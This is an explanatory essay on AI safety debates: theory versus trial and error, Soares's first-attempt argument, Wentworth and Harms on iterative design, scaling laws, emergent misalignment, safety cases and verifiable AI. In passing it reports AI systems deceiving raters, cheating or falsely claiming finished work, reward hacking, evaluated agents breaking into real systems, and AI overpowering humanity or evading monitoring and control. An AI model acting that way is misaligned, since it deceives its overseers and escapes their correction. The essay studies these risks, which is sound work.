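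Mars landings are also more forgiving than the term "one attempt" suggests, because each lander gets only one but NASA has had several landers. It lost *Mars Polar Lander* in December 1999, probably because the software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Including that loss, NASA has succeeded with nine of its ten main landers, an excellent record for exploration that includes several first uses of new methods. NASA achieved this record while able to investigate a failure, correct the design and build another lander, as it did after 1999.

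## AI systems: whether a usable theory exists and whether experience carries over

The engineers who landed *Curiosity* relied on laws of motion that also hold on Mars, and when NASA lost a lander it could build another. People who expect AI systems to become much more capable than humans disagree about whether their builders will have either advantage. Nobody has found comparable laws for intelligence, and if an AI escaped human control, people might not be able to try again.

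### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to a way of thinking he had noticed among colleagues, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate that followed. Realists expect intelligence to have a simple and powerful theory, as momentum does. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Ngo thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness. Biologists need that concept, but they can't write a short equation for an animal's fitness because it depends on the whole animal and its environment. He argued that human thinking and neural networks are similarly messy.

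Ngo was also worried about extrapolation. People can predict one another fairly well by assuming that everyone has consistent beliefs and goals. He asked how well the same assumption would work for a far more intelligent being. The error might be small, like that of using Newton's physics where relativity is slightly more accurate, or it might be large, like that of a caveman reasoning about outer space from his experience of throwing things.

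Kosoy replied that fitness has a mathematical definition, the expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. She distinguished a theory of a whole class of things from a description of one member. No simple equation gives the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory of planets could explain which coastlines are possible and which are likely. Similarly, a human brain may be full of evolutionary accidents even if a simple theory explains what minds are possible and how their abilities depend on computing power. Kosoy thought such a theory had to exist because rationality lets people find the right theory of anything else.

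This is a good answer to the complaint about messiness, but someone building a particular AI needs to know the details of that system. A general theory of minds will help her only if it rules out dangerous minds or gives her a way to recognise them.

Another participant doubted that good algorithms are simple enough to understand, and gave the example of multiplying two square tables of numbers. With *n* rows in each table, the ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps, a more complicated one about *n*^2.8, and a far more complicated one about *n*^2.4. For 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the three methods take about a billion, 250 million and 16 million steps. If intelligence is similar, the most capable systems may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about. Kosoy answered that mathematicians could still hope to prove how speed depends on complexity, even if the best algorithms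 have no short description. She thought neural networks were poorly understood because the field is young, and pointed out that people built cannons before Newton and engines before thermodynamics. The other participant thought it might be impossible to prove much about some complex things.

Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of agents at MIRI, objected to Ngo's framing. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and was worth studying anyway. In his version of the analogy, his colleagues were telling biologists they should want to discover evolution. Shah replied that physical theories let people build things in a way that an understanding of fitness does not. GPS would not work without relativity, but a scientist who wants to know how an antidepressant works will learn more by giving it to animals than by asking what makes animals fit. When Ben Pace, another participant,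 said that natural selection must have revolutionised medicine, Shah agreed that its mathematical theory, combined with genetics, had probably been very influential, which he credited to its precise predictions.

In response to Demski, Ngo distinguished understanding how something works from understanding what it is. People worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that electricity in a wire is a flow of electrons. He suspected that researchers would likewise learn what intelligence is by first studying how existing intelligent systems work. He was more doubtful about starting with a perfectly rational agent, as MIRI often did, because a concept can make sense in ordinary cases but not at the extreme. "Perfect fitness", for example, doesn't seem to mean anything. Demski answered that much of MIRI's work started from the ideal and tried to adapt it to agents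 with limited computing power.

Ngo later wrote that his position had shifted dramatically and that he now accepted something very close to the realism he had criticised. His reversal suggests that the analogies on both sides were too loose to settle the matter, though it does not show that a theory exists.

### Building on an imprecise theory

Shah's own argument doesn't depend on intelligence being beyond theory. He claimed, with weak confidence, that an imprecise theory can support conclusions one level above it but not two or more. When a theory makes extremely precise predictions, engineers can build one abstraction on another without worrying that the lower ones will fail. One participant objected that people have built companies on imprecise theories of management, and a government on an imprecise theory of liberty. Shah accepted the examples but counted them as one level up. As he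 understood it, MIRI's work needed more than one level, because its theories would have to change how people do machine learning, and the new methods would then have to produce a safe AI.

If a designer draws three inferences in a row, each independent and 80 percent reliable, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

| Reliability of each inference | All hold after 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
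|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The chain's reliability also depends on how far the inferences fail independently. With three 80 percent inferences, it ranges from 40 percent if no two ever fail together to 80 percent if all three always do. A long chain can still be reliable. The simulation of *Curiosity*'s landing combined a great many physical relations, but most of them were very reliable.

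The participant who had mentioned companies replied that designers can allow for errors if they know how large the errors are. A computer can keep running when some of its transistors fail, because the levels above them tolerate some faults. If a designer has three independent ways of reaching a conclusion, each 80 percent reliable, and goes with the majority, she will be right about 90 percent of the time. But she needs to know that the errors are independent and how often they occur. Shah doubted that a theory of intelligence would provide limits tight enough to be useful. As far as he knew, existing theories of how neural networks perform on new data provided such limits only in special cases, which did not include the main successes of deep learning.

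*Something like realism about rationality* points out a gap in Shah's argument. Even a precise theory of how to build an agent from scratch might explain little about a neural network trained without it. MIRI's supporters can answer that they hope for basic insights that help with many problems, and don't expect to derive a complete design from axioms.

The multiplication also assumes that nobody checks the intermediate conclusions. If a designer can test the first inference before relying on it for the second, errors do not build up in the same way. An imprecise theory may therefore be good enough for designers who can test as they go, as the F-1's engineers could. Whether AI researchers can do this depends on how much of what they learn from weaker systems also holds for stronger ones.

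### The first attempt

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued in his 2023 essay on AI as a science that this experience will stop applying at the most dangerous point, when an AI can do its own scientific research and could use it to overpower humanity, because the AI will never have faced that situation in training. He compared the AI to Bob, a man people are considering making dictator. They might first test him by letting him play dictator of a town. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he will do when he commands an army.

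Researchers could try to make an AI believe that it has such power. They would then need a theory of how it thinks to judge whether the imitation was close enough, and the first real test of that theory would come when the AI actually had that power. Soares added that even excellent theories can fail in a new regime. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in a billion at the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but at 90 percent of the speed of light it gives less than a third of the true value. Before relativity, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit. Soares concluded that humanity should stop trying to build such systems and look for another route to a good future.

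He and Yudkowsky made the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their central claim as a prediction that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The book uses space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security as examples of how hard it is to get a dangerous or inaccessible system right in advance. The record of Mars landings only partly supports this, because several new landing methods worked on the first try, though in a field with good theory.

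Some critics think the book claims more than its arguments can support. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain some of their premises. Commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she said she would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but objected that the book set out to show that current techniques will necessarily fail and showed at most that they might. According to a review in Lawfare, the thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

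The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book in similar terms. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can easily be more than 90 percent confident in all the assumptions behind a hopeful view, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance, so this was not the claim he had disputed. Both are right, but the 10 percent argument matters more to anyone deciding whether to build the system. The *Challenger* engineers had good reason to oppose the launch even though they could not show that it would end in disaster.

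*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the task more narrowly. Researchers have to ensure, on the first try that matters for safety, that an AI's motivations remain safe on the inputs it will actually meet, particularly those that give it a chance to go rogue. They don't have to ensure this for every conceivable input, which makes the problem easier, but they still have to work out in advance what chances to go rogue a more capable system will have.

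### Problems that trial and error can miss

People might also fail to correct an AI because they never notice what is wrong. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) observes that engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argues that people will probably survive if this process works for AI, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. This advice includes no estimate of how likely those cases are.

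Wentworth's first example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his screen. The programmers soon stop the program from reporting its errors. Customers have at least as many problems as before, but the executive no longer sees them. Wentworth thinks developers do something similar when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's outputs and the developers train it to earn better ratings. This training removes some real faults, but it also favours faults that the raters tend to overlook. This can happen even if the AI is too simple to intend to deceive them.

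A designer may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly, and publishes the plans without asking whether the design could easily become a bomb. Tests of the generator would not have prompted the question. If she asked another AI for advice, she might not be able to judge the answer. A medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder would have the same problem. He would see a man pouring water through a heap of dung. If one adviser said the result would explode and another said it would let the enemy see from afar, he would know too little to tell which was right.

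Other harms appear too slowly for short tests to detect. Leaded petrol made engines run better, and no laboratory test of an engine would have revealed what the lead did to people. To detect that harm, researchers would have had to expose a large population to leaded petrol for decades, as its widespread use did.

Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, accepts that all of these dangers are real but doubts that they make failure certain. He imagines an AI about as capable as a team of a thousand very intelligent people. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, though they only partly understand what that involves. They can read its reasoning, examine its internal workings and set traps for it. Harms gives a 25 percent chance of disaster from a sudden jump in ability, 50 percent from deception or hidden problems,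 and 70 percent from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. He calls this thinking aloud. Harms thinks that trying would be reckless and would probably fail, while Wentworth is sure that it would fail.

They also disagree about how much can be learned about an AI from its behaviour. Harms compares the AI to a student learning algebra. A student who passes one easy test may have memorised a trick, but if she also solves harder problems alone in a room and explains the principles in an essay, a teacher can eventually conclude that she knows algebra. Wentworth answers that developers who reward an AI for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions select for the appearance, which may be easier to produce than a real search. In his experience, people who measure something easy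 in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the measurement. That seems too strong as a general rule, since measuring the recovery time of the F-1 was useful to its engineers, though they had physical reasons to think it was related to the failure they feared.

### The case for learning by degrees

Shah was the first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on how to develop AI that matches highly skilled people at most intellectual tasks. The paper assumes that capabilities will increase without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them. If that holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of AI and discover mistaken assumptions as they appear.

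The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an AI that does what people want, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. In case this fails, developers also monitor the AI and restrict what it can access, so that even a misaligned system does limited harm. A failure then requires both defences to break, although a sufficiently capable AI could break both.

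In 2026 Shah said his personal plan, as far as he had one, was to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He thought the two lines of defence could be extended to superintelligence, but expected to be surprised along the way. A critic wanted a more detailed roadmap and offered to bet that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both had one early on. Shah replied that the 2025 paper met that standard. In his experience, teams can plan a project of up to about ten person-years in detail, but not a large and important one.

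Shah also accepted part of the first-attempt argument, that a method developed on AIs that cannot take over must at some point work on AIs that can. But he thought the gap between these two kinds of AI was much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3, Google's model of late 2025, and superintelligence. If researchers keep pace with each generation, they only have to extrapolate from one to the next.

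This is a strong reply to anyone who imagines researchers applying today's methods directly to a superintelligence. It does not fully answer the point about Bob, who is no cleverer commanding the army than he was in the town. The last step may be a small increase in capability and still change which actions are open to the AI. Researchers would also have to know which generation was the first that could take over, because they get no second try with that one.

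Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, made a related objection by comparing AI to new employees. He asked Shah to imagine an organisation that hires ten thousand copies of one worker who thinks 50 times faster than everyone else. The copies soon help run recruitment. If they have bad motives, they can hire more workers like themselves, so one hiring mistake can lead to them controlling the organisation. Kokotajlo added that current AI systems sometimes cheat on assignments or claim to have finished work they have not done.

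Shah thought Kokotajlo had too high an opinion of ordinary employees, who also flatter their managers, bluff, and prepare for interviews. Organisations have imperfect ways of coping with such people, and developers have many more ways to examine and control an AI. However, Shah agreed that the evidence so far should not do much to reassure anyone about the risk of AIs secretly plotting against their developers, because today's systems are not capable enough for their behaviour to show much either way. His case depends on researchers continuing to learn, not on years of good behaviour having shown that AI is safe, as a service record might for an airliner.

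Some people who expect alignment to be manageable complain that pessimists count only failures as evidence. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, alarmed users with strange and threatening replies. They argue that anyone who took this as evidence that alignment is hard should treat better behavior from later chatbots as evidence against that view. This argument is correct unless the pessimist's theory, like Yudkowsky's, predicts trouble only from stronger systems.

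One of Soares's readers defended learning by experiment with the example of the Wright brothers. In 1901 the brothers found that the published figures on lift were unreliable, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 wing shapes. By the end of 1902, before they added an engine, they had made over a thousand glides and worked out how to steer. They learned to control an aircraft by improving it, which they could not have done if someone had required them to solve steering first. But they could survive most glider crashes, whereas Soares's argument is about a failure that would kill everyone.

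The same reader described a small failure from his own attempts to train a language model. A second model judged each piece of text by answering yes or no, and each yes earned the first model a reward. Because a language model is more likely to write a word that has just appeared, any text containing "yes" made the judge more likely to answer yes. The trained model first became more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", then used the word several times in each sentence, and finally wrote nothing else. A standard penalty for straying too far from the original model did not prevent this, because the original model also assigns a high probability to another "yes" after many of them.

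This supports Shah, because the fault grew gradually and researchers could see it coming. It also illustrates Wentworth's worry, because the usual remedy of stopping training before the output looks strange removes only the visible part of the problem. By then the wrong reward has already influenced the model. The reader preferred to change the penalty or the reward so that the fault would never develop.

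### What scaling laws predict

Researchers do have one kind of theory that extrapolates impressively. An AI scaling law is a curve fitted to past training runs that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and published one of the best-known versions in 2022:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

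Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. *L* is the average error in predicting the next token, calculated from the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right one. A model with 70 billion values trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should have an error of 1.94. Making both ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computing and lowers the error to 1.81. The model then typically gives the right token a probability of 16 percent instead of 14 percent.

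OpenAI very accurately predicted the final error of GPT-4, its 2023 model, by fitting a similar curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. But these formulas are only fitted curves, and their predictions depend on the fit. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI re-examined DeepMind's data and got a different fit. The original and revised formulas give errors of 1.94 and 1.97 for the model just described, 1.81 and 1.89 for the one ten times larger, and 1.69 and 1.82 for a model of unlimited size and data. As with the sagging platform, the formulas nearly agree within the range of the data and differ more outside it.

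Neither version predicts what a model with an error of 1.81 will be able to do. A small improvement at each step can make a large difference to a long task. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets 90 percent of steps right will finish it 12 percent of the time, and one that gets 99 percent right will finish it 82 percent of the time. Performance can also worsen as models get larger and then improve. On one test, models had to judge whether a bet that turned out badly had been wise, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered almost every question correctly.

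Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results on 46 tasks to see how often performance improved smoothly and predictably as training error fell. It did on 18 (39 percent). On the others, it jumped suddenly, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using a different text to measure the training error, could change the pattern completely.

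The results they reanalysed came from fairly small models, and noisy measurements can hide a real trend. Researchers have had more success predicting the average over many tasks, because irregularities partly cancel out. But a developer worried about one dangerous ability in the next model, such as breaking into a computer network, has to predict that ability in particular. Even a perfect scaling law for capability would not predict a model's tendency to misbehave, which Shah expects to change less smoothly.

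### Emergent misalignment

A discovery published in February 2025 allows a rough test of whether experts can foresee changes in a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. They then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions on other subjects. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

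Two comparisons narrowed down the cause. Models did not change in this way when they were trained on secure code, or when they were trained on the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. So the flaws alone were not responsible, and the apparent intention behind them seems to have mattered, though the experiment could not show how.

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while studying something else. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. This is a better test than asking people afterwards, when almost any result can seem obvious. But it is only one survey about one finding, and Betley and colleagues presumably ran it because they were surprised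 themselves.

The people surveyed had worked with language models for years but had received little feedback on this kind of question, and Kahneman and Klein would expect intuition to fail under those conditions. An informal theory might have done better. Someone who thought of a language model as imitating characters could have guessed that training it to write code as a malicious programmer would bring out other traits of a malicious character. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found patterns of internal activity in such models that corresponded to such personas. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

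Soares could therefore cite the episode because experienced people did not foresee how a small change in training would affect a system they used every day, so nobody should assume that they will foresee larger surprises in stronger systems. Shah could cite it because researchers found the problem in a harmless experiment and had a partial explanation and a remedy within months. The researchers could do this because the model did nothing to conceal the change.

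Researchers also rely on assumptions about the experiments themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had broken into the real systems of other organisations, because the evaluators had wrongly assumed that the test environments were isolated.

### Safety cases and guarantees

Developers who expect to learn from experience still need a way to decide when they have learned enough. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed relying on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators began to require one for each offshore oil platform after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe, whereas NASA's managers in effect demanded before the *Challenger* launch that critics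 prove the danger.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make. The first is that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the second is that monitoring and restrictions would stop it if it tried. If the system is too capable for either argument, the developer would have to show that it can be trusted to behave well. Eventually, she might rely on the judgment of other AI systems that she had already shown to be trustworthy. The first argument needs the least theory, but it stops working as capabilities grow. The later ones depend on knowing how an AI's motivations will carry over to new situations, a question Soares says nobody can answer.

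An accident in military aviation shows how a safety case can go wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case, completed only about a year earlier, had missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for over 30 years. The people involved had collected documents to support a conclusion they already believed.

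An AI company under commercial pressure has at least as strong a motive to believe that its product is safe. Outside reviewers can help, but Soares doubts that they could tell good arguments from bad ones. He imagines officials hearing from three companies. One says its AI rarely uses bad language, another says its tests have found no ability to deceive, and the third says it has set its AIs to watch one another. He thinks the officials will have no sound basis for choosing among them without a mature science of how these systems work. Parnas's reviewers at least had a specification of the software they were judging.

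People who put more trust in mathematics have proposed replacing much of this judgment with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a system with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI's actions satisfy the specification according to the world model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that they don't. For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the world model would describe how the lines and power stations respond to its commands, and the specification might forbid overloading a line.

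An important advantage of the proposal over trying to prove things about a neural network directly is that the verifier checks what the AI proposes to do, so nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at it. This avoids much of the dispute over whether intelligence has a simple theory. It also fits the experience with compilers, where proofs eliminated a class of errors that years of ordinary use had not.

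But it moves the difficulty into the world model, which was Shah's objection to safety proofs from the beginning. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody is close to having models of the physical world detailed and accurate enough for the strongest guarantees that supporters have discussed. A proof that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, would require a model of the human body that biologists do not have. The specification is no easier, because "harm" has no agreed mathematical definition.

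Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include its own uncertainty, and a verifier can check an action against a range of models and judge it by the worst result, much as the Los Alamos physicists exaggerated the rate at which nitrogen might burn. Engineers can also begin with narrow tasks. This approach is reasonable for an electricity grid, where they already have equations for most of what can happen and can keep the AI away from everything else. Kosoy's conditions for trusting her own theory show how much more a general system would need. An AI that does scientific research has to act in situations nobody has modelled yet, and a verifier that rejected every action with unknown effects would prevent most of the research.
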